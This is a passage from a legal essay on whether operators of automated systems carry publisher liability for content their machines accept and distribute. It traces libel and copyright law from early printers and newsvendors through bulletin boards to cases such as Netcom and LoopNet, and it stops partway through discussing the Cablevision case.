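# Whether an operator is liable as a publisher when a machine does the publishing

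## Publishers, distributors and carriers: how the law sorted them before computers

Publisher liability is legal responsibility for content as if one had issued it oneself. A newspaper company has this liability for what it prints. FindLaw's *System Operator Liability* notes that this ordinarily includes articles the company took from a freelance journalist or a news wire. Whether an operator should have it too is a harder question. An operator is a person or company that runs an automated system for others to use, such as a web forum, search engine or video platform. The system accepts, stores and distributes other people's content, usually before any employee has read it.

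In 1984 police arrested Thomas Tcimpidis because a user had posted stolen telephone credit card numbers on the bulletin board he ran in Los Angeles, a computer that callers reached by telephone to leave and read messages. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges, but according to FindLaw some other operators shut down their boards rather than face the same risk. Legislatures have since written special rules for online services, chiefly Section 230 in the United States and the hosting exemption in the European Union. Those rules are hard to understand without knowing the categories that courts had worked out for printers, newsvendors, libraries and telephone companies. Most of that older law concerns libel, a written statement that damages someone's reputation.

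### Everyone who took part was a publisher

In libel law, the word "publisher" covers far more people than the firms that issue books or papers. Under the traditional rule, as the Supreme Court of Canada summed it up in *Crookes v. Newton* (2011), a claimant has to show that the defendant, by any act, conveyed the defamatory meaning to at least one third party who received it. It made no difference what kind of act it was or how it helped the words reach that person.

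A group of English prosecutions from 1728 illustrates how far this went. The High Court of Australia retold them in *Fairfax Media Publications Pty Ltd v Voller* (2021), a case about readers' comments on Facebook. *Mist's Weekly Journal* had printed a fake piece of Persian history that libelled the king and his family. The court convicted a printer's servant as a publisher, although he only clapped down the press and there was little or no evidence that he understood what the paper meant. A compositor who had set one of the two columns on each page escaped liability as a publisher only because nobody proved that his pages had gone out, and he was still liable as a printer. The keeper of a pamphlet shop, who had been ill in bed more than a mile away, went free because the jury would not convict her and the Attorney-General finally gave up. The Chief Justice thought that a servant who carries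 a libel for his master must answer for it, even if "he cannot so much as write or read".

The explanation may lie partly in an accident of criminal law. Criminal courts did not distinguish helpers from principals in lesser offences, and two of the Australian judges, Gageler and Gordon, accept that an early textbook version of the publication rule could have come from that practice. But civil courts had their own reason for keeping the rule. The wrong in defamation is the communication itself, and the harm done when a third person reads the words is the same whoever handed them over. So in *Webb v Bloch* (1928) the High Court found that the members of a committee had published a circular that their solicitor wrote and sent out, though some of them had no idea what was in it. The only mental requirement that survives in the Australian cases is that the defendant took part voluntarily, whether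 or not they knew the content.

Liability was also strict, so good faith and reasonable care did not excuse a publisher. The standard authority is the House of Lords' decision in *Hulton & Co. v. Jones* (1909). The *Sunday Chronicle* had run a sketch of life at a French seaside resort that made discreditable remarks about an "Artemus Jones", a name the writer and editor believed they had made up. A real Artemus Jones sued. People who knew him testified that they had taken the article to be about him, and a jury awarded him £1,750. Lord Loreburn, the Lord Chancellor, upheld the award. He said that a man might publish a false statement honestly and reasonably believing it to be true and still have no defence, because he had injured the claimant.

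The facts were less extreme than the rule, since Jones had once written for the same newspaper and Loreburn thought the jury was entitled to find some recklessness in the paper's conduct. A publisher that chooses its own articles can usually check them, and strict liability puts the cost of not checking on the publisher. That reasoning is much weaker when applied to someone who did not choose the article.

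The rule is now milder in the United States. *A Pothole on the Information Superhighway* (Maxson, 1997) traces the change to *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 decision in which the Supreme Court read the First Amendment as a limit on libel suits. Under *Sullivan* and the cases that followed it, public officials and public figures who sue a media company must prove that it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. American writers still call a newspaper's responsibility "publisher liability", but it is often not strict in the English sense.

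### People who pass things on unread

Taken literally, the publication rule made every porter and newsboy liable for the libels they delivered, and judges were uneasy about this quite early. In *Day v Bream* (1837), the defendant was a porter at a coach office who had delivered parcels of defamatory handbills. The judge told the jury that the porter was liable on the face of it, because he had put the libel into circulation, but that they should find for him if he had delivered the parcels in the course of business and showed that he did not know what was in them.

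The case that lawyers usually treat as the starting point, *Emmens v Pottle* (1885), came half a century later. A firm of newsvendors had sold, in the ordinary course of trade, an issue of a paper called *Money* that contained a libel. The Court of Appeal held that the firm was liable unless it proved that it did not know the paper contained a libel, that its ignorance was not due to its own negligence, and that it had no ground for supposing the paper was likely to contain libellous matter. The jury had found these facts in the newsvendors' favour, so they won.

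Lord Esher, who presided, argued mainly from consequences. He warned that otherwise every carrier of a newspaper containing a libel would be liable, according to a report printed a few months later in a New Zealand newspaper, the Feilding Star's *Law of Libel* (1886). He thought a rule that unreasonable and unjust could not be part of the common law. Lord Justice Bowen reasoned that "a newspaper is not like a fire", because a man may carry a newspaper about without having to assume that it will hurt somebody.

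This is the defence of innocent dissemination, under which a distributor escapes liability if he neither knew nor should have known that an item was defamatory. The judges in *Emmens* gave very brief reasons on the spot, to a claimant who had no lawyer, and the High Court of Australia concedes that the defence "cannot be said to be rooted in principle". It exists because distributors could not otherwise carry on their trade.

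Because of the requirement about the character of the paper, a distributor who knew that a paper was the libellous kind could not defend himself by saying he had not read a particular issue. The Manawatu Herald's *The Law of Libel* (1908) reports a New Zealand judge's ruling that year on a man who distributed *Wellington Truth*. The judge held that anyone who undertook to distribute "such a paper" took the risk of spreading whatever libels it contained.

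*Vizetelly v Mudie's Select Library* (1900) tested the requirement about negligence. According to Quimbee's summary, *Vizetelly v. Mudie's Select Library, Ltd*, Vizetelly had already sued over a book and settled, and as part of the settlement the book's publisher issued public notices offering to replace the offending pages in every copy. Mudie's, a large business that both lent and sold books, went on lending and selling its copies. One of the proprietors testified that nobody there knew of the libel, the earlier lawsuit or the offer, and that the staff did not read every book they stocked and had not read this one. The jury still found for Vizetelly, and the Court of Appeal let the verdict stand. The library may well not have known about the libel, but a careful library would have seen the notices. Lawyers now call this constructive knowledge, meaning that courts treat people as knowing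 what they had good reason to know, even if they did not know it.

*Mudie's* required libraries to attend to warnings about their stock but not to read it all, which would be a far larger job. Much of the later law on complaints to internet companies concerns how much a duty to attend to warnings requires.

Judges have disagreed about what the defence does. Lord Esher suggested that innocent newsvendors "did not publish the libel". The High Court of Australia takes the view that they did publish it but the law excuses them. The difference affects the burden of proof. If the distributor is a publisher with an excuse, it must prove that it took due care, and it loses if it cannot, even if the claimant has no evidence of carelessness.

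The defence was available to subordinate publishers, such as booksellers and messengers, but not to primary publishers. In *Thompson v Australian Capital Television* (1996), a Canberra station had relayed a current affairs programme live from a Sydney station. It could not use the defence, even though it had no chance to examine the interview that contained the libel. Evidently, a broadcaster did not become a subordinate publisher just because it had not seen the content in advance.

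### The bookseller and the Constitution

In the United States, the protection of distributors came to rest on a different basis. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Smith v. California* reports that Eleazer Smith, a 72-year-old Los Angeles bookseller, was sentenced to 30 days in jail over a pulp novel, *Sweeter Than Life*, that he had never read. The city ordinance made it a crime to have an obscene book in a shop that sold books, and the California courts interpreted it as requiring no proof that the bookseller knew what the book contained.

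The U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. California* (1959) reversed the conviction. The state had compared the ordinance to food and drug laws, under which a seller of bad food is guilty however careful he was. The Court accepted that the Constitution allows such strict rules for food sellers, but rejected the comparison. It reasoned that a bookseller who faces jail for books he has not inspected will stock only those he has inspected, and one person can inspect very few. Lawful books would disappear from the shops along with the obscene ones, so the bookseller's burden, Justice Brennan wrote, "would become the public's burden".

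*Emmens* protected the newsvendor because liability would be unfair to him, whereas *Smith* protects the bookseller for the sake of his customers, whether or not he deserves sympathy.

*Smith* was a narrow decision in a criminal obscenity case. The Court expressly left open what sort of knowledge a state must prove and whether it could ever require a bookseller to investigate further. It also said that a jury may infer knowledge from the circumstances even if the bookseller denies it. Justice Black, who agreed with the result, thought this made the victory close to worthless, since a city could add a few words about knowledge to its ordinance and keep prosecuting.

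### Carriers, and the three classes together

Telephone companies are further removed from the content than booksellers are. Courts distinguished them from telegraph companies by whether employees took part in conveying the message. In the nineteenth century, a telegraph clerk took down a customer's message and sent it to a second clerk, who wrote it out for delivery. Courts held that the telegraph company was as much a publisher of the telegram as the customer was. A telephone company was not a publisher of what callers said, because they spoke directly to the listener over its equipment and no employee took part. A telegraph company that replaced its clerks with a machine would therefore have an obvious argument that it, too, was not a publisher.

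Maxson gives further reasons for the carrier's immunity: its role is passive, it only leases its equipment to the user, and as a regulated business it may not refuse to transmit a message. Many online operators can refuse any message, so the last reason does not apply to them.

By contrast, courts treated radio and television broadcasters as publishers of everything they aired, including an unscripted remark in a live discussion or a banner that a demonstrator pushed in front of the camera.

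| Class | Who belongs | What must be proved | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Newspapers, magazines, broadcasters | That the defendant communicated the libel to a third person; traditionally no proof of knowledge or fault, though US constitutional law now often requires fault | They choose the content or have editorial control over it |
| Distributor | Newsvendors, booksellers, libraries, delivery people | Actual or constructive knowledge. In the US the claimant proves it; under the English and Australian cases the distributor has to disprove it | They cannot read everything they handle, and readers would lose lawful material if they had to |
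| Conduit | Telephone companies | Normally not liable at all | They play a passive part and may not turn messages away |

### Direct and secondary liability in copyright

Copyright law instead distinguishes direct from secondary liability. Direct liability falls on whoever makes or distributes the unlawful copy, and it is strict, so it does not depend on knowledge. FindLaw gives the example of film processors whom courts held liable merely for processing customers' film. Secondary liability is liability for someone else's infringement, and it takes two forms. Contributory liability applies to a person who knows of the infringement and induces or materially helps it. Vicarious liability applies to a person who has the right and ability to control the infringer and profits directly, such as the owner of a dance hall where a band plays songs without permission. Operators have fought hard over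 who makes an automatic copy because a direct infringer is liable even without the knowledge that contributory liability requires.

### Acceptance, storage and distribution

These classes reflect three jobs: accepting an item for publication, keeping copies where people can get them, and delivering copies to readers.

In a print business, the editor decided what to accept, normally by reading it. The newspaper company was liable for that decision as a publisher. Newsvendors, porters and messengers handled delivery, which they could do without reading anything.

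Booksellers and libraries both stored and delivered publications, so courts seldom had to consider storage alone. The clearest exceptions involve material that someone put up on another's property. In *Byrne v Deane* (1937), somebody had put up a verse in a golf club, and two of the three appeal judges thought that the club's directors, who could have taken it down but chose not to, had consented to its continued publication. *Internet Defamation Law and Publication by Omission* (Turner, 2014) describes an Australian case with a stricter test. Posters glued to bus shelters accused a man named Urbanchich of being a war criminal. He asked the transport authority to remove them, but they stayed up for another month. The judge held that knowing of the posters and being able to remove them did not make the authority a publisher unless the jury also inferred that it had in some way accepted responsibility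 for their staying there. Someone who merely owns the surface therefore starts from a better position than a newsvendor, who is a publisher from the moment of sale and has to prove an excuse.

When a user posts a message to a web forum, software accepts it, and a server stores it and sends a copy to everyone who opens the page. Within about a second, one company has done the work of an editor, a library and a newsvendor without any employee reading the message.

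## The two arguments and what each assumes

The substitution argument is that replacing a human publishing worker with a machine does not change the operator's liability. The competing knowledge argument is that an operator should be liable only for content it knows about or has been told about.

Kaminski recalls in *The Developing Law of AI* that early discussion of AI and law centred on what should happen when a machine replaces a driver, a doctor or a judge. The question is more awkward in publishing, because courts already treated the various workers who handled a newspaper differently from one another.

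### The substitution argument

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The operator chose the machine, set the rules it follows and earns money from it.
2. An unlawful item does the same harm whether a person or a program let it through.
3. If a person had done the machine's job, the operator would have been liable for the result.
4. An excuse that covers machines but not people rewards firms for dismissing the people who used to read.

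It follows that the operator should be liable for the machine's work to the same extent as for the worker's.

Schneier and Sanders (2026) wrote the newspaper column *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* after a German court decided in June 2026 to hold Google liable for the AI-written summaries it shows with search results. They argue that a company would be liable for mistakes in such summaries if it hired people to write them, and that excusing it because it used a program would be a "massive handout". Firms would then have little reason to keep paying human writers, lawyers or doctors, they argue, if software was cheaper and also removed the liability. They accept that some AI products might never be profitable under their rule, and say they are fine with that.

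The argument is strongest for programs that write summaries, because human writers do the same job and a newspaper is clearly liable for what its writers produce. Schneier and Sanders are more cautious about other people's posts. They think a site that merely lists posts newest first behaves largely like a carrier, and that sites came to resemble publishers only when algorithms began to decide who sees what.

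An older, official version of this argument came in 2019 from the Expert Group on Liability for New Technologies, which advised the European Commission. It recommended that a firm that would be liable for a human helper should not avoid that liability by using a machine instead. For example, if a surgical robot injures a patient through a malfunction nobody could have foreseen, the hospital should pay, even if it took every precaution. To decide what counts as a mistake by a machine, the group proposed applying the standard for human helpers until machines do the job better than people, and after that comparing the machine with the technology the operator could be expected to use.

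Two of the four premises give less support than they seem to. The first is that the operator chose the machine and earns money from it, but the same is true of a telephone company and its equipment, and courts did not hold telephone companies liable for what callers said. The second is that the harm is equal. That was also the reason for the old rule that made every porter a publisher, and judges found the results of that rule so harsh that they invented a defence. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that the operator would have been liable for a person doing the same job.

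An employer is normally vicariously liable for a wrong that an employee commits. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, summarises a statement on English law by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and new technology. The Taskforce's analysis is that nobody can be vicariously liable for software, because a program is not a legal person and so cannot commit the wrong. The injured person has to show that the operator itself did something wrong, which may not be hard. Chatterjee and Fromer (2019), in *Minds, Machines, and the Law*, point out that the standard American summary of agency law classes programs as instruments of the people who use them. What someone does with an instrument is that person's own act. But the operator of a website and the customer who types something into it both use the program, and it isn't obvious whose instrument it is.

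### A classified-ads office

A hypothetical office publishes a weekly sheet of small ads. A clerk at the counter reads each ad and accepts or refuses it. A filing room keeps old ads for customers to look up, and a delivery round takes the sheet to subscribers. One week the clerk accepts an ad warning readers that a named plumber steals from his customers. The accusation is false, but the clerk doesn't know that. Under the traditional rule, the office is liable as a publisher even though it acted in good faith.

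Suppose the owner first replaces the delivery round with software that emails the sheet to subscribers. If the plumber had sued the people who delivered the sheet, they could have pleaded innocent dissemination. Now nobody is left to plead that defence, but the office never relied on it. The office accepted the ad and put it in its own sheet, so its liability should stay the same. Few people on either side, if any, would disagree.

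The owner then replaces the filing room with a database that customers can search. The plumber writes to complain. In the old office, an employee would have had to pull the card from the cabinet, and after *Mudie's* an office that ignored such a letter could expect little sympathy. With a database, one search finds every copy of the ad. If anything, the duty to act on a complaint should be stronger than before, because acting on it takes less work. But the database could make things worse in one way, because the complaint may go to an inbox that no employee opens.

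Finally, the owner replaces the clerk with a web form that accepts any paid ad. The plumber's enemy fills it in, and the accusation is online before anyone has read it. A supporter of the substitution argument will conclude that nothing has changed, because the office, the ad and the injury to the plumber are the same. A supporter of the knowledge argument will object that the office has lost its chance to stop the ad.

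The older law gives some support to each argument. The office's liability did not depend on the clerk having read the ads. It would have been liable even if he had accepted them without a glance, much as the Canberra television station was liable for a live interview it had no chance to check. But the case for strict liability assumed that a publisher chooses its content, and the owner of the web form no longer does. He stopped voluntarily, to save money, which makes it harder to sympathize with him than with a newsvendor who has no time to read the papers he sells.

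Craigslist, the American classified-ads site, roughly resembles the office after the last step. A group of Chicago civil rights lawyers sued it over housing ads with phrases such as "NO MINORITIES". A federal statute forbids anyone to publish a housing ad that states such a preference, and courts regularly enforce it against newspapers. Writing for the federal appeals court, Easterbrook (2008) noted in *Chicago Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, Inc. v. Craigslist, Inc* that users posted more than 30 million notices a month and that fewer than 30 people ran the whole system. Craigslist won because of Section 230, but the figures matter for the substitution argument regardless of that statute. Craigslist had no earlier liability to keep, because it had not replaced any clerks, and a free or nearly free service of that size could not have existed with them.

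### Which human the machine replaces

"Liability stays as it was" could mean three different things even in the imaginary office, where there really was a clerk, because it is unclear whom the web form replaced. It may have replaced an advertising editor, who read the ads and turned some away, in which case the owner remains liable as a publisher. But the form doesn't read anything, and in that respect it is more like a newsagent who takes delivery of a bundle and puts it on the counter. The owner would then be liable only if he knew or should have known about the ad. Or one could say that customers now address the public directly over the owner's equipment, as callers do over a telephone line once somebody at the switchboard has connected them, and then he would normally not be liable at all.

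Easterbrook had the same trouble with Craigslist, because he thought online services resembled a newspaper's classified pages in some respects and a telephone company or a courier in others. This is the main difficulty for the substitution argument. Its supporters cannot resolve it by insisting that machines and people should be treated alike, because people in these different roles were not treated alike either.

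One way to answer is to look at what the software can do. Chatterjee and Fromer develop this idea for US copyright law, where courts require a direct infringer to have made the copy by a willed act. In a 2008 case about a cable company's remote video recorder, the court held that the recordings were made by the customers, not the company, whose system simply obeyed their commands. It added that the case would be different if a customer had asked an employee to make the copy. Chatterjee and Fromer imagine an internet in which a person replaces every server, copying whatever arrives and passing it on. It would work the same way, only slowly. Yet by the court's reasoning, each person would be making willed copies, while the actual servers make none.

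They argue that consciousness is unlikely to justify the difference, because copyright law already holds people liable for copying they are unaware of. The singer Michael Bolton, for example, lost a case over a song he had subconsciously copied from the Isley Brothers. They distinguish what a mental state feels like from its role in producing behaviour, and suggest that this role may be enough where the law is only protecting other people's rights. A machine might need only the ability to stop, assess the material and decline to copy it. A photocopier can't do this, but a more sophisticated program could, and its owner would then be directly liable for what it did, as for an employee.

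This test gives a usable answer for the ads office. A form that accepts every ad is close to a photocopier, while one that examines each ad and rejects some does the clerk's job. Unfortunately, an owner who installs the better form takes on more liability, so he has a reason to keep the worse one. Chatterjee and Fromer ask whether firms would design their machines to avoid liability, but they leave that open, along with exactly which abilities should count.

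The Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) take a different approach in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They start from the position that AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so any rule that depends on intention might let their users escape liability. The *Sullivan* rule on knowing or reckless falsehood is one such rule. It is hard to talk about what an algorithm knows, as the First Amendment scholar Lyrissa Lidsky says in Georgiev's article *A robot commits libel. Who is responsible?*

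Ayres and Balkin want courts to presume that a program intends the foreseeable results of what it does, and to hold the people behind it to objective standards. If the rule for a human speaker requires knowledge or recklessness, the people who design and run a program should instead have to take reasonable care, but if the human rule is already at least that strict, it should stay the same. They argue that nobody should be able to lower the duty of care by using a program in place of a person. Gervais and Nay (2026) make the related argument in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can treat what an AI system does as intentional for a particular legal purpose without making the system a legal person.

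They drop the knowledge requirement because, they argue, it exists to protect human freedom. People who fear a lawsuit over an honest mistake may keep quiet, whereas a program has no such fear. That is convincing for text a program composes, but less so for the ads office, where the speakers are the customers. The owner may fear a lawsuit and set the form to refuse any ad that criticises a tradesman. Customers with true complaints would then lose their ads too, which is what worried the Supreme Court in *Smith*.

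Still, this is probably the best reply to the question of which human the machine replaced, because it makes the question much less important. A court would ask whether a reasonable owner would have put this form in this job. An owner could not defend a form that accepts everything merely by pointing out that it does. But when Ayres and Balkin apply their view to chatbots that invent crimes, they compare the chatbot to a badly designed product and reject the comparison with a careless journalist. The designer is liable for negligence, not for every falsehood. Someone who wanted to use the substitution argument to hold operators strictly liable, like a newspaper, would have to accept a negligence standard instead.

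### The knowledge argument

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. Nobody deserves blame for an item without knowing about it.
2. No operator can read everything that users send in.
3. The user who posted the item is the real wrongdoer, and the injured person can sue that user.
4. Operators who are liable for items they have not seen will refuse lawful items along with the unlawful ones.

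Therefore an operator should be liable only after it learns of a particular item.

The claim about blame is persuasive when the penalty is jail, as it was for the bookseller in *Smith*. It is less persuasive when the question is who should pay for an injury. The *Sunday Chronicle* had to pay Artemus Jones although its editor thought Jones was imaginary, and an employer has to pay for an employee's carelessness even without having known of it. People who defend those rules say that someone has to bear the loss, and that the business that caused it is a better choice than the person it injured. They do not usually argue that the defendant was wicked.

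The claim that nobody can read everything was plainly true of Craigslist's staff. Easterbrook thought software would not help much, because a filter that blocked the word "white" would also block an ad for a red brick house with white trim. A current language model can easily tell a paint colour from a racial exclusion, but another of his examples is still hard. One ad mentioned a Catholic church and a "beautiful Buddhist Temple within one block". The civil rights lawyers took this as a hint about who was welcome, and Craigslist took it as a description of the neighbourhood. Better software cannot settle that dispute, because both sides read the same words and disagreed about what they implied. So an operator today may be able to have software read every item, but it cannot expect the software to judge every item correctly.

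How far an injured person can rely on suing the user depends on the kind of ad. Landlords want tenants to find them, and Easterbrook pointed out that the lawyers could use the ads to identify landlords and sue those who discriminated. The plumber's enemy, however, does not want to be found. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) describes a real case of this kind. In 2018 an unidentified person posted an ad on a Romanian classifieds site saying that a woman was offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The site took the ad down within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

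Under the knowledge argument, the site had done everything it should. But the court held that European data protection law requires such a site to identify ads containing sensitive personal data before they go online, and to check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent. It reasoned that although a user had placed the ad, the public could see it only because of the marketplace. Easterbrook had rejected much the same point about Craigslist. He said a site "causes" an ad only by providing a place for it, and if that were enough, the makers of the advertiser's computer and software would have caused it too. The comparison is weak because the site shows the ad to people, which a computer maker does not do.

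The prediction that operators would refuse lawful material comes from *Smith*, and American judges have repeated it for the internet. Seng (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Information Intermediaries*, quotes a 1997 appeals court that thought it impossible for services to screen millions of postings. The court thought that services liable for each posting might sharply limit what people could post. This prediction is about how businesses behave, and it could hold under strict liability even if it does not hold under a duty to take reasonable care.

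### Choosing not to know

If the owner of the ads office is liable only for what he knows, he has good reason to know very little. He can do without the clerk, decline to buy a filter and leave the complaints inbox unopened, all of which also save him money. Easterbrook's court had raised a similar worry about Section 230 in an earlier case. It reasoned that services that are immune whether or not they take precautions can be expected to "take the do-nothing option", since precautions are expensive and drive away customers. A rule based on knowledge could be worse in this respect, because looking at the ads would create the liability.

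Seng worries that automation makes this easier. He describes firms putting "decisional firewalls" between themselves and what their own systems offer to users. His most disturbing example is Backpage, another classifieds site. Three plaintiffs who had been sex trafficked as minors alleged, among other things, that the site had crippled its own filter so that ads with misspellings such as "brly legal" and "high schl" could appear. The court found that Section 230 protected the site.

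Supporters of the knowledge argument have a good answer to Backpage. A firm that weakens a filter because of what it catches already knows a great deal about its ads, and no sensible rule would let the firm plead ignorance. Supporters can also use the idea of constructive knowledge from *Mudie's* to argue more generally that an owner who ignores his inbox should be in the same position as one who has read it.

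That answer works when the owner ignored a warning, but it is harder to apply when he has had no complaint about the plumber's ad and simply never looks. He surely knows that among millions of ads some are unlawful. If that general knowledge is enough, he is liable for every unlawful ad, and the knowledge argument becomes strict liability. If only knowledge of the particular ad counts, he has a reason not to look. The obvious compromise is to treat him as knowing what he would have learned by taking reasonable precautions. But that is very nearly the duty of care that Ayres and Balkin propose, starting from the other argument.

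Even then, the two camps would disagree about an ad that gets through despite reasonable precautions. The Expert Group made the hospital pay for its robot's unforeseeable failure, and the same approach would make the owner pay the plumber. Under the knowledge argument, the plumber would bear the loss himself unless he could find the person who wrote the ad.

Better software only partly closes this gap. A program could flag the ad because it accuses a named plumber of theft, which the old clerk would also have noticed, but neither could tell from the words whether the accusation was true. The clerk might have telephoned the plumber to ask, but an employee handling a million ads a month will not. A rule that depends on knowledge therefore has to specify whether the owner must know that the ad contains an accusation or that the accusation is false.

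## Whose act is an automatic copy? The answer in US copyright law

Direct infringement does not require knowledge, so copyright cases about automatic copying depend largely on who did the copying. American law gives a copyright owner several rights, including the rights to reproduce a work, to distribute copies to the public, and to display or perform it publicly. Anyone who does one of these things without permission infringes. This rule was fairly easy to apply when copying took a printing press, but it is harder to apply when one person sends a message and thousands of computers copy it.

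*Playboy v. Frena* (1993) was one of the first cases on this question. George Frena ran a small bulletin board in Florida that carried files of erotic pictures, 170 of them from Playboy's publications. He said that subscribers had uploaded them without his knowledge and that he removed them as soon as he received the summons. The federal court still held him directly liable. It reasoned that he had distributed and displayed Playboy's pictures by supplying a product that contained unauthorized copies, whoever had made them, and that his ignorance could affect only the damages.

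This was harsh, but the same rule applied to shops. Copyright law has no equivalent of innocent dissemination, so a shop that unknowingly sells pirated magazines also infringes the distribution right. The court treated Frena as it would have treated a shopkeeper, which is the right approach under the substitution argument. An operator could therefore escape liability only by showing that he had not done the act at all.

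### Netcom and the copying machine

Two years later a federal judge in California accepted an argument of that kind in *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom On-Line Communication Services Inc* (Whyte, 1995). Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister who had become a critic of the church, had posted parts of the writings of its founder, L. Ron Hubbard, to a discussion group on Usenet, a worldwide collection of such groups with no central computer. The owners of Hubbard's copyrights sued Erlich and the two operators whose machines had carried the posts.

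Erlich connected by telephone and modem to a bulletin board that Thomas Klemesrud ran from his home for about 500 paying users. Klemesrud's computer automatically stored each message, and software then copied it to the computers of Netcom, a large access provider that connected the board to the internet. Netcom's server made the message available to neighbouring Usenet servers, which did the same for others, and within hours every Usenet site in the world had it. Messages stayed on Klemesrud's computer for three days and on Netcom's for eleven.

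The copyright owners had first asked both operators to keep Erlich off their systems. Klemesrud asked for proof that they owned the copyrights, and they refused to provide it. Netcom answered that it could not check Erlich's posts in advance and could not exclude him without excluding everyone else on Klemesrud's board.

Netcom's computers clearly held copies. An appeals court had decided in *MAI Systems v. Peak* (1993) that loading a program into a computer's memory makes a copy. But in that case the defendant's repairman had switched the computer on. Netcom had only installed and maintained a system that forwarded whatever it received, and Erlich had triggered the copying.

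Judge Whyte compared Netcom to the owner of a copying machine who lets the public use it. Customers may infringe directly when they copy a protected book, but courts treat the owner as, at most, a contributory infringer. Although copyright liability is strict, Whyte wrote, there should still be "some element of volition or causation", and he found none where a third party merely uses the defendant's system to make a copy. Lawyers now call this the volitional conduct requirement. To infringe directly, a defendant must cause the copy to be made, and owning the machine that makes it is not enough.

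Judge Whyte was at least as worried about how far liability would extend. If Netcom's automatic copy infringed, so did the copy on every other Usenet server, since they were all made the same way. The copyright owners sometimes said they wanted to hold liable only operators who ignored a warning. He replied that a warning cannot make a copy a direct infringement, because direct infringement doesn't depend on what the operator knows. He also saw no need to read the statute so broadly, since Erlich was plainly liable already.

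*Frena* supported the claim against Netcom, but the judge read it as a decision about distribution and display, not copying. He doubted that it was right even about those, because a bulletin board that automatically passes on everything does not cause the distribution any more than it causes the copying. Erlich could have reached the same readers through countless other access providers. And unlike Frena, Netcom kept no archive of files for its customers, so it could hardly be said to supply a product.

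The copying machine is a good comparison for the copy on Netcom's disk but a poorer one for the distribution that followed, because a photocopier does not send its copies to strangers around the world. When Judge Whyte turned to Netcom's secondary liability, he chose a comparison less favourable to the company, with radio stations that courts had held liable for rebroadcasting an infringing programme.

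### What the warning letter changed

Whyte granted only part of Netcom's request for judgment without a trial, holding that Netcom might still be liable as a contributory infringer.

Netcom did not know about Erlich's posts until the copyright owners wrote to it at the end of December 1994, and the judge would not hold it responsible for anything it was by then too late to stop. Its position was weaker after the letter, because it admitted that it had not even looked at the posts. Had it looked, the copyright notices in them would have led it to investigate. If the owners could prove that Netcom knew or should have known of the infringement, its failure to cancel the message would count as substantial participation.

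Netcom had also objected that no operator can tell whether a copyright is valid or whether a critic's quotation is fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence. The judge had some sympathy with the point about fair use. An operator is not liable for leaving a work up if it cannot reasonably check the claim, whether because there may be a fair use defence, because the copies carry no copyright notice or because the complainant sends no supporting documents. But Netcom could not insist on certainty before acting.

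The vicarious liability claim failed. There was evidence that Netcom could control its users, since it had suspended accounts more than a thousand times and could delete individual posts. But it charged a fixed fee, and nobody showed that infringement brought it extra money.

The court in *Netcom* thus reached the result that the knowledge argument supports, although its reasoning about direct liability did not depend on knowledge. Netcom was in roughly the same legal position as the library in *Mudie's*.

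### A program that collects for its owner

After *Netcom*, operators had an incentive to describe their businesses as systems that ran themselves. Webbworld, a Texas firm, tried this in *Playboy v. Webbworld* (1997). It sold monthly subscriptions to a website of adult pictures, some of which belonged to Playboy. Its software went through selected newsgroups, discarded the text, kept the images, made small previews of them and put them on the site. Webbworld argued that it was a conduit like Netcom and had no control over what strangers posted to the newsgroups.

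The court held Webbworld directly liable. Netcom had sold access to the internet, whereas Webbworld sold the pictures, in effect as a shop. Webbworld could not control the people who posted to newsgroups, but it could control which newsgroups it took from and what it put on its own site. The court thought that if Webbworld could not run such a business lawfully, this raised doubts about the business and did not excuse Webbworld.

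Webbworld's system was about as automatic as Netcom's. The important difference is who set off the copying. The people who posted the pictures had sent them to a newsgroup and had no dealings with Webbworld, whose program copied them from there. So a court could not plausibly attribute the copy on Webbworld's own server to any user. The substitution argument leads to the right answer here without much difficulty. An employee told to visit the same newsgroups each morning and save the pictures would have done the same job, and the firm would have been liable for that work too.

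### An employee who looked at every photo

In *CoStar v. LoopNet* (2004), unlike in *Webbworld*, a person did look at the images. LoopNet ran a website where property brokers advertised commercial buildings. When a broker uploaded a photograph, an employee glanced at it to check that it showed commercial property and had no obvious sign that someone else owned it, then clicked a button to accept or reject it. CoStar, a property data company, found hundreds of its photographs on the site.

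A federal appeals court decided that LoopNet was not a direct infringer. The copyright lawyer Clarida (2024) writes in *Looking for "The Person Who Actually Presses the Button"* that the majority required a person whose conduct "causes in some meaningful way an infringement". The majority found that the broker who uploads the picture begins the process, and that the employee's click was not enough to make the infringement LoopNet's. It compared LoopNet to a copy shop owner who posts a guard at the door to turn away customers with obviously protected books. The guard reduces infringement, so it would be odd if hiring one made the owner an infringer.

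One judge dissented, arguing that the employee made a conscious choice about each image and that nothing appeared on the site until she had made it. That is surely the more natural reading of "volition". It also fits the old libel rule, since LoopNet's employee did almost exactly what the clerk in the imaginary ads office did.

The effect of the other rule favours the majority. If a few seconds' inspection made LoopNet strictly liable for every photo, it would be sensible for the company to stop inspecting, and the site would then carry more stolen pictures. The majority avoided rewarding an operator for choosing not to know. But under its definition of "volition", a person can look at a picture, decide to put it online, click a button to do so and still not have performed the act of copying.

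The same court later showed that LoopNet did not protect every automatic copy. In *Quantum v. Sprint* (2009), software copied itself into memory whenever Sprint's computers started up. Sprint argued that the copying was involuntary, but the court disagreed because Sprint's own employees, not outside users, had started the machines.

### Recording and streaming at a customer's command

Chatterjee and Fromer criticise the reasoning in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a case about a cable company's remote video recorder. The company, Cablevision, stored customers' recordings on its own servers instead of in a box at home. The trial judge held Cablevision directly liable for the copies, partly because it had complete discretion over which channels customers could record.

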